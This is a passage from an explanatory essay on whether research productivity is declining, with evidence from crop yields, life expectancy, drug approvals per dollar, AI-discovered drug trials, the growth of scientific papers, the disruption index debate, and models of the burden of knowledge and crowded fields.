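Excluding maintenance research would only slightly reduce the measured fall in research productivity. If the shares found by Sparger and colleagues apply to corn, research aimed at higher yields fell from 65 to 59 percent of the total. Effort on that research then rose about 4.8-fold, compared with 5.3-fold for all research.

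The other possible correction is to count the losses that research prevents as part of its output. Suppose corn yields would fall by 1 percent a year without research, and their actual growth slowed from 2.5 to 1.1 percent a year. Research then added 3.5 percent a year at the start and 2.1 percent at the end. The fall in research productivity would be about 38-fold instead of 52-fold, which is still large. The true rate of loss without research is hard to measure.

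### Whether yields are levelling off

Corn yields are still rising in Iowa, the leading American state for corn, where the forecast for 2026 is a record 219 bushels per acre. Iowa Farm Bureau's *USDA Releases Delayed November WASDE after Skipping October Report* puts the state's trend since 1996 at an increase of 2.35 bushels per acre each year, compared with 1.88 for the country.

A recent slowdown could still have gone undetected. The 93 percent fit of the national trend implies that yields typically differ from the trend line by about 10 bushels. With that much variation, detecting a complete halt in yield growth would take about 11 years of data, and detecting a halving of the yearly gain would take 17 or 18.

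Wheat yields have levelled off in parts of Europe. French yields have hardly risen since the mid-1990s, and British yields have stayed near 8 tonnes per hectare for about as long. In France, agronomists compared farm yields with trials of new varieties and found that breeders were still making progress, but hotter, drier weather while the grain was filling had cancelled much of the gain on farms. Farm yields can therefore level off even while breeders continue to improve varieties.

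The absolute limit on yields depends on photosynthesis. Corn can store at most about 6 percent of the energy in sunlight, and wheat and soybeans about 4.6 percent. If a Midwestern cornfield intercepts 2,000 megajoules per square metre in a summer and half the dry weight of the plants is grain, 6 percent gives a limit of roughly 650 bushels per acre. The Virginia farmer David Hula came close in 2023, with 624 bushels per acre on an irrigated contest plot. The average US corn yield is between a quarter and a third of the limit, so it can double once more but not twice. If it rises by 1.9 bushels per acre a year, it will take over 240 years to reach the limit.

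Ordinary farms will probably level off much sooner. Agronomists use crop models to estimate what current varieties could yield with the available rain, ideal care and no pests. Average yields in a region tend to stop rising at around 80 percent of this potential, because the last few bushels cost more to grow than they sell for. Estimates often put Midwestern corn farms at 70 to 80 percent already. If those estimates are right, better farming can add only a little more, and most further growth must come from varieties with a higher potential.

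## New medicines and length of life

Human life expectancy has grown like corn yields, by a steady amount rather than a steady percentage. In 1840 Swedish women had the longest life expectancy of any nation, a little over 45 years. By about 2000 Japanese women held the record, at almost 85. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, plotted the record across those 160 years and found that it rose by about 2.4 years every decade. A straight line explains 99 percent of the variation. The yearly gain was about 0.5 percent of life expectancy at the start and 0.3 percent at the end.

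Many experts had expected life expectancy to reach a limit. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that it could not exceed 64.75 years without radical innovations, unaware that life expectancy for women in New Zealand had passed 65 seven years earlier. Where life expectancy has since exceeded a published limit, it did so an average of five years after publication. Oeppen and Vaupel thought it reasonable to extend their trend line, which would bring record life expectancy to 100 around 2060.

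Record life expectancy has since risen more slowly. At the old pace it would now be about 91, but the life expectancy of Japanese women was 87.33 in 2025, according to Japan Today's *Japanese women lead world in life expectancy for 41st straight year*. The pandemic explains only part of the gap, because gains had already slowed before it. Japanese women gained just under three years between 2000 and 2019, or about 1.5 years a decade.

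### Why saving infants adds more years

Life expectancy at birth is the average age that newborns would reach if they faced today's death rates throughout their lives. Progress against one cause of death raises it by roughly

share of deaths from that cause × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate.

In Sweden around 1840, roughly 15 percent of babies died in their first year, and a one-year-old could expect to live about 50 more years. Halving infant deaths therefore added 0.5 × 0.15 × 50, or nearly four years, to life expectancy at birth. In Japan today about 0.2 percent of babies die in their first year, so halving infant deaths would add about a month.

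Preventing a death in old age adds fewer years of life than preventing an early one, because an old person who survives one disease soon faces others. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky estimates in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* that curing all cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy, and curing heart disease about 4.5. Curing every fatal disease would bring life expectancy to about 90.

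Record life expectancy kept rising in a straight line until 2000 because older people began to live longer as the gains among children ran out. Between 1950 and about 2000, the remaining life expectancy of a 65-year-old Japanese woman grew from 13 to 22 years. According to *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy*, the demographers Vallin and Meslé objected that the line is a series of segments, each produced by a different change in health. If they are right, life expectancy has risen through a succession of separate advances, as lighting did with new kinds of lamps, and the straight line so far does not guarantee another advance.

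A steady rise in life expectancy can still come from compounding progress against death. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every six to eight years. If death rates halved at every age, 70-year-olds would face the risk that people six to eight years younger face now, and lives would lengthen by about as much. If death rates kept falling by 2 to 3 percent a year, life expectancy would therefore rise by about 2.4 years every decade.

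### How much progress has slowed

In 1990 Olshansky predicted that life expectancy would level off at around 85 years, 88 for women and 82 for men, unless researchers found a way to slow ageing itself. His follow-up paper, *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), covers the eight longest-lived countries, Hong Kong and the United States from 1990 to 2019. Gains slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, which had made much of their progress recently, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024) reports that the annual gain fell below 0.2 years in several countries.

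Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by 6.5 years after 1990, according to UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, a statement from Olshansky's university. Averaged over the whole 29-year period, that is about 2.2 years a decade, close to the historical pace. The case for a slowdown therefore depends on the later years and on how little there is left to gain. Old-age death rates fell by 30.2 percent over the period, and a second fall of that size would add only 2.5 years, according to the passages in Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*. The 30.2 percent fall is about 1.2 percent a year, around half of what the historical pace would require.

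These figures combine the death rates of people born in many different years. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, instead followed groups of people born in the same year, and forecast death rates for the ages they had not yet reached. In the leading countries, women's life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For women born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods put the gain at 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, which is 37 to 52 percent slower. None of these later groups is forecast to reach a life expectancy of 100, which women born in 1980 would have reached if the earlier trend had continued.

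In Switzerland, which often leads the ranking, 54 percent of the slowdown comes from children under five and 70 percent from people under 20. Everyone in the study has already passed those ages, so this part of the slowdown is based on recorded deaths. The forecasts for old age are less certain. When Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, several gave life expectancies that were too low. For the leading countries, the average error was 13 to 79 percent of the gap that the same method now forecasts between the old trend and future life expectancy. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, Swiss life expectancy would rise by 0.32 years per birth year, compared with 0.52 before.

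In *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy* (2024), Jdanov and Jasilionis replied to Olshansky's team that forecasters should also consider the longest-lived groups within countries. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues did this for 450 regions of Western Europe in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026). The table gives the average gain in life expectancy in days per year.

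| Regions | Men, 1992–99 | Men, 2000–09 | Men, 2010–19 | Women, 1992–99 | Women, 2000–09 | Women, 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest life expectancy | 64 | 85 | 96 | 56 | 45 | 48 |
| Top tenth | 90 | 97 | 77 | 60 | 66 | 44 |
| Average | 101 | 100 | 65 | 72 | 68 | 40 |
| Bottom tenth | 129 | 106 | 59 | 94 | 75 | 39 |

In the record-holding regions, men's life expectancy rose by 2.6 years a decade in the 2010s, with no sign of a ceiling. Women's rose by 1.3 years a decade, about half of Oeppen and Vaupel's pace. Women's gains have been fairly steady since 1992, but slower than in the previous century and a half. The record-holding regions are also unusual. One of them, the Swiss canton of Zug, has low taxes that attract rich people, who tend to live longer wherever they are. Olshansky rejects the argument from such groups, pointing out that most people cannot run a mile in under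 four minutes even though some can.

Much of the recent slowdown doesn't seem to come from a biological limit. Bonnet and colleagues find that it is closely associated with deaths between ages 55 and 74, and death rates at those ages rose in large parts of Germany and France. The slowdown was greatest in regions that were already behind, whereas a limit set by ageing should show up most where people live longest. Norway avoided the slowdown, but *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* finds that progress against heart disease and cancer slowed in many countries after 2011, while obesity increased.

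American life expectancy has stalled too. It was 78.9 years in 2014 and 79.0 in 2024, according to official figures. Bloom and colleagues, however, described a steady gain of 1.8 years a decade since 1950 and saw no sign of a slowdown. Drug deaths and weak progress against heart disease account for much of the stagnation in the 2010s, so it is poor evidence that medical researchers have run out of ideas.

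### Fewer new drugs per billion dollars

Counting new drugs measures the results of research separately from diet, drug abuse and other influences on health. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, compared American drug approvals with the industry's research spending. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars halved about every nine years, an 80-fold fall. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backward.

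The first of four main proposed causes is called the "better than the Beatles" problem, after an imaginary music business in which every new song has to beat the Beatles, whose records are free and never become boring. A new drug similarly has to improve on old ones that become cheap when their patents expire. This problem is different from running out of easy discoveries. A slightly better cholesterol pill might be as easy to find as the last one, but few insurers would pay for it when the last one costs pennies.

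The second cause is caution among regulators. After the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, a 1962 American law required companies to prove that new drugs work. Regulators tend to tighten the rules after a disaster and rarely loosen them later. The third cause is companies' tendency to add research staff and projects with little regard for efficiency, because being first to sell a new kind of drug was so profitable. In the law of motion, this duplication of effort would appear as a lambda below one.

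The last cause is a change in how companies look for drugs. They used to test relatively few compounds on animals or living tissue. Later they chose a protein that seemed to matter in a disease and screened huge collections of compounds for any that acted on it. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold. But a compound that acts on the chosen protein is useless if the protein has little effect on the disease, and companies often discover this only in expensive trials on patients.

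Scannell and colleagues did not estimate how much each cause contributed. Stricter rules and wasteful spending would reduce the number of drugs per dollar even if good ideas were as easy to find as ever, so the 80-fold fall can't be used to estimate beta.

Bloom and colleagues made a similar count using their own measure of effort. The effective number of researchers rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, then recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level. Halving every nine years would have produced a 17-fold fall by 2007. Part of the difference arises because they divide spending by wages, which grew faster than prices. They also use a lenient benchmark that treats productivity as constant if the same number of researchers produces the same number of drugs each year. The choice between percentage and absolute gains therefore cannot explain the fall.

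### Whether the recovery lasted

The table below extends the comparison using approvals by the main drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and research spending by members of PhRMA, the American drug industry association. The spending figures are approximate.

| Period | New drugs per year | Research spending per year (2025 dollars) | New drugs per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
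| 2008–12 | 28 | about $70 billion | 0.4 |
| 2015–19 | 44 | about $95 billion | 0.5 |
| 2021–25 | 48 | about $110 billion | 0.4 |

The FDA centre approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025, about twice as many as in a typical year of the 2000s. Spending rose nearly as fast, so the recovery in drugs per dollar levelled off in the late 2010s and may have partly reversed. Even so, the long decline has not resumed. If Eroom's law had continued after 2010, companies would now get about 0.14 new drugs per billion dollars.

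*Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) credited the change partly to better information, including genetic evidence about which proteins matter in a disease. Companies had also moved towards rare diseases and cancers, where patients have few alternatives and regulators often accept smaller trials. This shift makes the Beatles problem less severe, but about half of recent approvals are for rare diseases, so many new drugs help relatively few people.

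The spending data probably make recent productivity look too high. Small biotechnology companies now discover more than half of new drugs, and many of these companies don't belong to PhRMA. Large companies often buy the drugs late in development, so the drug count includes them but the spending data leave out much of the earlier research. The data also leave out spending by small companies that failed.

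A count of drugs also gives a minor variation on an existing treatment the same weight as a cure for hepatitis C. It counts the cancer drug pembrolizumab once, in 2014, although the FDA has since approved it for dozens of further uses. It excludes vaccines and gene therapies because another FDA centre approves them.

### Years of life saved per clinical trial

Bloom and colleagues tried to measure the benefit more closely by counting years of life saved, using the formula given above for the effect of a falling death rate on life expectancy. They measured research effort by counting scientific publications about each disease, first all of them and then only those reporting clinical trials.

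| Disease | Publications | Years saved per publication | Trials | Years saved per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | up 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold | up 14-fold | down 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | up 5.9-fold | down 8.2-fold | up 16-fold | down 23-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | up 5.1-fold | down 5.3-fold | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |

The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. For breast cancer, the figure fell from around 16 to less than one. Both figures had risen substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, which suggests that ideas in a field can become easier to find before they become harder.

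The result for cancer as a whole depends heavily on the measure of effort. Years saved per publication barely fell, while years saved per trial fell almost fivefold. Trials are closer to treatment than publications are, but counting them measures effort poorly, because a study of 30 patients counts as much as one of 10,000. Researchers have also become more likely to publish their trials, partly because journals and regulators began to require public registration. Some of the 14-fold increase in trials may reflect more complete reporting.

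The measure of benefit also has problems. For cancer, it relies on the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis. Earlier diagnosis raises that share even if patients die on the same date as before. Breast screening spread across the United States in the 1980s, which probably inflated the gains of that decade and made the later fall look steeper. For heart disease, Bloom and colleagues used the death rate of everyone aged 55 to 64, which avoids this problem. But much of the fall in that rate came from people smoking less, which was not a result of cardiology trials. None of the measures includes relief from pain or disability.

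The heart disease result still seems fairly robust. Deaths fell no faster as research grew, whichever count of publications is used, and the years of life saved per unit of research effort fell at least fivefold. Bloom and colleagues do not calculate a beta for medicine, because they measure its output in years rather than as a percentage gain.

### What AI drug discovery has achieved

On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit, and Phase 3 trials test the benefit in many more patients. AI software identified the protein that rentosertib blocks and helped design the molecule. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI in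 *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026).

The earlier evidence is encouraging but thin. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 71 patients one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. With about 18 patients in each group, the ranges of uncertainty for these two results overlap.

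Whether rentosertib is first depends on what counts as AI. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, which chemists designed with physics-based simulation and machine learning, had succeeded in Phase 3 trials by the end of 2025. Other candidates have failed. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment did not work in Phase 2. In 2025, Recursion dropped a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

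In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023 succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40 to 65 percent. In Phase 2 only 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about the usual rate, but with so few molecules the true rate could be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The comparison also isn't controlled, since some AI companies chose proteins that other researchers had already shown to be good targets.

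If the Phase 1 advantage is real and later success rates stay the same, the share of candidates that reach patients would roughly double, from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent. A doubling would offset about nine years of Eroom's law. The gain would be larger if AI also cut the cost of finding candidates, but laboratory tools have improved enormously before without producing more drugs per dollar.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models drug discovery as a search in which companies rank compounds by a laboratory test and take the best into trials. If the test poorly predicts what happens in patients, screening more compounds mostly finds ones that do well on the test but not necessarily in patients. In this model, raising the correlation between test results and results in patients by 0.1 can help more than screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. AI that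 predicts benefit in patients could therefore help far more than AI that only designs molecules faster, but the Phase 2 results so far do not show such an improvement.

Even a successful drug candidate spends most of its development in trials. Insilico began its search in 2019 and had a candidate within about 18 months. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, for a total of about eleven, compared with the typical 10 to 15. Forecasts of greatly accelerated biology therefore depend on faster trials as well as faster laboratory work, but large trials in lung fibrosis usually follow each patient for a year.

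## Scientific papers and discoveries

Bloom and colleagues measured effort in medical research by counting published papers. Many other researchers treat papers as the output of science, and by that measure science has compounded for more than three centuries. The historian Derek de Solla Price made this pattern famous in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He estimated that the number of scientific journals founded had reached about ten by 1750, 100 by the early nineteenth century, 1,000 by mid-century and 10,000 by 1900. He found that the scientific literature doubled every 10 to 15 years.

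Price thought this growth had to level off. If science grew another hundredfold, he joked, there would be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. He expected growth to follow an S-curve, and thought science had probably passed the curve's midpoint in the 1940s or 1950s.

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases to estimate growth in the total number of publications up to 2018. They estimated average growth of 4.1 percent a year, which doubles the total every 17.3 years.

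| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.9% | 24.5 |
| 1815–1881 | 5.6% | 12.6 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.8% | 18.7 |
| 1952–2018 | 5.1% | 14.0 |

At the midpoint of a logistic curve, the total is half the ceiling, so it can double only once more. At the rate in the last row, the literature grew about 26-fold between 1952 and 2018. Price was therefore wrong about when growth would level off, at least for publications.

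Bornmann and colleagues also fitted a single logistic curve to the whole record. It fitted worse than a single exponential for all publications, but slightly better for the physical and technical sciences alone. Separate exponentials for each period fitted far better than either single curve. Bornmann's team linked the slower growth after 1881 to depressions and world wars, but did not test that explanation.

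The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the data. In an earlier study with the same title, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) found that the number of papers in one large database, Web of Science, grew by about 3 percent a year from 1980 to 2012. When they instead counted the works cited in those papers, by the year each work was published, growth was about 8 percent a year from the interwar period to the end of the twentieth century. The first method misses publications outside the database, while the second exaggerates growth because scientists rarely cite very old work.

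*The Scientization of Science* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2025) attributes the continued growth in scientific papers to the worldwide expansion of education, which gave many more universities the capacity to do research. This expansion may only have postponed the plateau that Price predicted.

### Why papers measure activity better than knowledge

Most of the growth in papers seems to come from growth in the number of scientists. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. Scientists put their names on more papers over time, but they also had more co-authors on each paper. After Fanelli and Larivière adjusted for co-authorship, the number of papers per scientist had not risen, and in most cases had fallen.

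The number of papers therefore tracks research effort (I in the law of motion) more closely than the level of knowledge (A). Effort and knowledge can grow at very different rates, as research effort and technology have in the American economy.

A count of papers also gives a minor result the same weight as the discovery of DNA's structure. Scientists whose careers depend on publishing have a reason to split one result across several papers, and the science writer Philip Ball describes young researchers being encouraged to do this. *Science is getting harder*, a survey of several indicators, reports no slowdown in the number of papers but argues that a discovery of a given size now takes more work. Testing that claim requires some measure of a discovery's size.

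### Asking scientists to compare Nobel prizes

For their 2018 essay *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen gave scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and asked which was more important. A physicist might compare the discovery of the neutron with that of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. In physics, 93 researchers from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs.

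Collison and Nielsen assigned each discovery to the decade when scientists made it, rather than the decade when it won a Nobel Prize. A decade's score was the share of comparisons that its discoveries won against those of other decades. Physics scored highest from the 1910s to the 1930s, when physicists developed quantum mechanics. Its score then declined, with a partial recovery in the 1960s. In chemistry and medicine, scores rose slightly in the second half of the 20th century. The comparison ended with the 1980s because few later discoveries had won a prize by the time of the study.

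The number of scientists and the amount spent on science grew enormously over the same decades. Collison and Nielsen concluded that each dollar or hour spent on science was producing much less progress than before.

The survey does not measure how many important discoveries a decade produced, because the committees award only one prize per field each year. But a larger number of discoveries should have raised a decade's scores. Suppose one decade produces ten times as many discoveries as another, with the same mix of major and minor ones. The best discovery of the two decades combined then has a 10 in 11 chance of coming from the more productive decade. If committees reliably chose the best work, recent decades should have won most of their comparisons with early ones, but in physics they did not.

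Hindsight may explain part of this result. Physicists learned quantum mechanics as students and have seen what later researchers built on it, while newer discoveries have had less time to prove useful. The prizes also leave out newer fields such as computer science. If the best opportunities moved to those fields, discoveries in physics could become less important without science as a whole slowing down.

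### The disruption index

Citations offer a way to measure importance without asking for anyone's opinion. If later papers cite a paper but ignore the work it was based on, it may have replaced that work. If they cite both, it probably added to an existing line of research. The disruption index, also called the CD index, turns this idea into a number:

index = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. Researchers usually count citations over five years. The index runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is the most disruptive.

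| The paper's record | F | B | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two references, both in the database | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| The same paper, references missing from the database | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A similar paper with 30 references | 3 | 5 | 60 | −0.03 |

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published an analysis in *Nature* of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average disruption index for papers in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to zero in 2010, and for those in the social sciences from 0.52 to 0.04. Patents also became less disruptive. The number of highly disruptive papers and patents published each year stayed roughly constant, but they became a smaller share of a growing literature.

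The result soon reached policymakers. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) says the White House cites it in *A New Golden Age*, a report on reforming American research.

### How much of the decline is real

The second row of the example shows a serious problem with the index, which automatically gives the maximum score to any cited paper with no recorded references. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue that such papers account for the decline. A bug in the plotting software Park's team used omitted 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 from their graph of scores, but those papers still counted towards the averages.

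Park's team did not have permission to share its Web of Science data, so Holst and colleagues examined the references in another database, SciSciNet. There, 97 percent of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. The critics looked up 100 of these papers, and 93 did have references in the original document. Records without references are less common among recent papers because databases have become more complete. When the critics removed these records, the decline for papers disappeared and the decline for patents shrank. Randomly shuffling the citations while keeping each paper's number of references also reproduced the decline.

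Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that SciSciNet has nearly three times as many works without references as the data they had used. This is partly because the critics included editorials, news items and other documents that rarely cite anything. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, which recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. Park and colleagues added that some works without references really are disruptive, such as early biotechnology patents that cited no earlier patent.

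They then repeated the analysis without papers that lacked references. The average paper's disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also applied the critics' statistical model to the original data and found a decline of 0.082 for papers, close to the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

Both sides may be partly right. The adjusted decline of 0.082 is not trivial, but it is only about a fifth of the falls of 0.36 and 0.48 in the original averages, so the adjustments remove most of the fall reported in 2023. Missing references may not explain the whole difference, because the model also adjusts for changes in citation habits. Park and colleagues emphasise statistical significance, but in a sample of over 20 million papers even tiny differences are significant.

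*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. The critique was by then titled *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, a weaker claim than the 2024 version's. In a statement from VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, Vincent Ginis said that their result shows that the earlier study was not a reliable basis for claiming that science is becoming less groundbreaking, but does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says that more than 100 independent studies have found a decline, some of them without using citations. But those that use the disruption index may share its faults. In October, Curry (2026) described the dispute in *Meta Morsels 3* as not fully resolved.

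Longer reference lists create another problem, as the third row of the example shows. The more references a paper has, the more likely later papers are to cite at least one of them anyway. This pushes the index towards zero or below even if the paper's contribution is the same. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) makes this case against using the index to compare periods. Park's team had adjusted for the number of references, but the dispute is partly about whether such adjustments work.

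Funk told Marketplace in *Disruptive advancements in science are slowing, new report shows* (2023) that the decline was surprisingly similar across fields. If scientists were running out of easy discoveries, he argued, an old field like physics should have declined earlier than the newer social sciences. But faults in the data could also produce similar declines in every field. Until researchers agree on how large the decline is, its similarity across fields is weak evidence about its cause.

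### The burden of knowledge

A field could become less productive even with plenty left to discover, because new researchers first have to learn what earlier ones found. Benjamin F. Jones (2009) developed this idea in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers can study for longer, which leaves less time for research, or learn a narrower area. Narrow specialists then have to work in larger teams to solve problems that one person could once solve alone.

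American patent records from the late twentieth century fit this account. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17 percent per decade. Inventors also became less likely to move between fields. The records also supported a less obvious prediction of Jones's model, that fields with more to learn would have larger teams and narrower specialists but not older first-time inventors. In the model, people in those fields respond by specialising rather than by studying longer.

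In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones found that the average age at which Nobel winners and great inventors did their most important work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Later generations started at an older age and did not make up for it by being more productive late in life.

Teams could have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper communication or more expensive equipment. The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a better test. Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead in some subfields, and much of their work became available in the West only after 1990. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016) found that team sizes then grew faster in those subfields than in others, so having more knowledge to learn does seem to have led to larger teams.

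The burden of knowledge probably explains only part of the fall in research productivity. If Jones's trends continued for 50 years, teams would become about 2.2 times as large, and inventors would lose three years from a career of perhaps 40. If each team produced no more than before, output per inventor would fall by a factor of about 2.4. American research productivity has been falling by about 5 percent a year, or 13-fold over 50 years. That leaves a factor of more than 5 unexplained, and the gap is larger if bigger teams also make bigger advances. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, points out that the number of active researchers has grown greatly even after adjusting for longer training.

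Because this burden grows with the amount of existing knowledge, it raises beta in the law of motion.

### Crowded fields

Too many researchers working in a field at once could also slow it down. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that as a field publishes more papers each year, citations become more concentrated on papers that are already famous. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000.

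Chu and Evans suggest that readers and reviewers cannot keep up with so many papers, so they fall back on well-known work, and new ideas struggle to get attention. The most-cited papers stay at the top for longer, and a new paper is less likely to join them. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) note in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* that Chu and Evans found slower progress per person in larger fields, even among equally mature ones. This makes it less likely that large fields are slow merely because they have used up their easy discoveries. The evidence still relies on citations, which may become more concentrated in a large field even if its researchers keep making good discoveries.

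Nunn and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how crowding alone can reduce progress per person. Each of N researchers stands on a rung of a ladder of knowledge and acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. Researchers on the highest occupied rung discover the next one when they act. Everyone else catches up with the leaders when they act.

Just after a discovery, only one person stands on the top rung, so the next action will almost certainly be someone else catching up. Each such action adds a person to the top rung and makes the next discovery more likely. After n actions, the chance that nobody has yet made a discovery is about e^(−n²/(2N)). Adding up these chances gives an average of about √(πN/2) actions per discovery. The community performs N actions per unit of time, so it climbs at a speed of

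N / √(πN/2) = √(2N/π).

A community of 100 researchers therefore climbs about 8 rungs per unit of time, and one of 10,000 climbs about 80. A hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, even though no rung is harder to reach than the one before. The share of actions that lead to a discovery falls from about 8 percent to 0.8 percent, and researchers spend the remaining actions catching up. This corresponds to a lambda of one half in the law of motion.

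In another version of the model, researchers do not know who is ahead, and they divide their time between discovery and learning from a randomly chosen colleague. If they split it equally, a lone researcher climbs 0.5 rungs per unit of time, two climb about 0.72, and no community of any size can climb more than 1.36. Larger communities should spend a larger share of their time learning.

Nunn and colleagues did not fit the model to data, and its use of a single ladder makes crowding look worse than it has to be. If 10,000 researchers split into 100 separate fields of 100, each field climbs 8 rungs, for a total of 800 instead of the 80 they would climb on one ladder. New fields can therefore relieve crowding, provided that their discoveries are as valuable and do not depend on keeping up with all the other fields.

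When research expands suddenly, crowding limits the gain immediately, while the burden of knowledge slows progress only later, as knowledge accumulates.

### Whether institutions have got worse

*Below the Surface* (2026) describes a 1948 story by the physicist Leo Szilard about a rich man who wants to slow down science. He is advised to set up a foundation in which leading scientists spend their time reviewing grant applications. Other scientists would then pursue whatever the reviewers were likely to approve.

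Some explanations of the slowdown resemble Szilard's satire. Ritter writes that many economists favour the view that ideas are getting harder to find, whereas the White House science office seems to blame problems at funding agencies and universities. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, describes excessive competition, overly cautious research and heavy bureaucracy at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major American funder of basic science. Ball also mentions review panels that prefer safe but mediocre proposals.

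Falling research productivity is compatible with both views. Ritter notes that *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* mainly measures whether growth per unit of research has fallen, rather than why. In the law of motion, worse institutions would lower theta, the constant that converts effort into progress. If institutions have worsened, an estimate of beta that assumes a constant theta would be too high, and better funding rules could recover some of the lost progress.

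There is good evidence that funding rules matter. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and tolerates early failure, with similar scientists on ordinary government grants. The Howard Hughes scientists produced about twice as many papers in the most-cited 1 percent. But this comparison shows only that one system worked better than another at the time, and institutions would have had to become steadily worse for decades to explain a long slowdown.

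Research productivity also fell in industries where companies paid for much of the research themselves, including chips and corn seed. Cautious grant panels cannot have been the direct cause there, though weaker university science may have given companies less to build on. Institutional decline therefore seems unlikely to be the main explanation across the cases, even if it has done damage in universities.

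Public research can be worth its cost even when its productivity is falling. Ritter cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each dollar of federal non-defence research adds $2 to $5 to American output over the following three decades.

Changes in how agencies award grants could provide better evidence about the role of institutions. According to the Good Science Project's *Recent Metascience News/Links*, the NSF now lets staff rely on as few as one outside review of a proposal, instead of at least three. If it applied the new rule to randomly chosen proposals, researchers could compare the results. They would still have to decide what counts as a better result, and Faherty notes that no rigorous measure of the quality of scientific work is widely accepted.

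## Patents and the firms that file them

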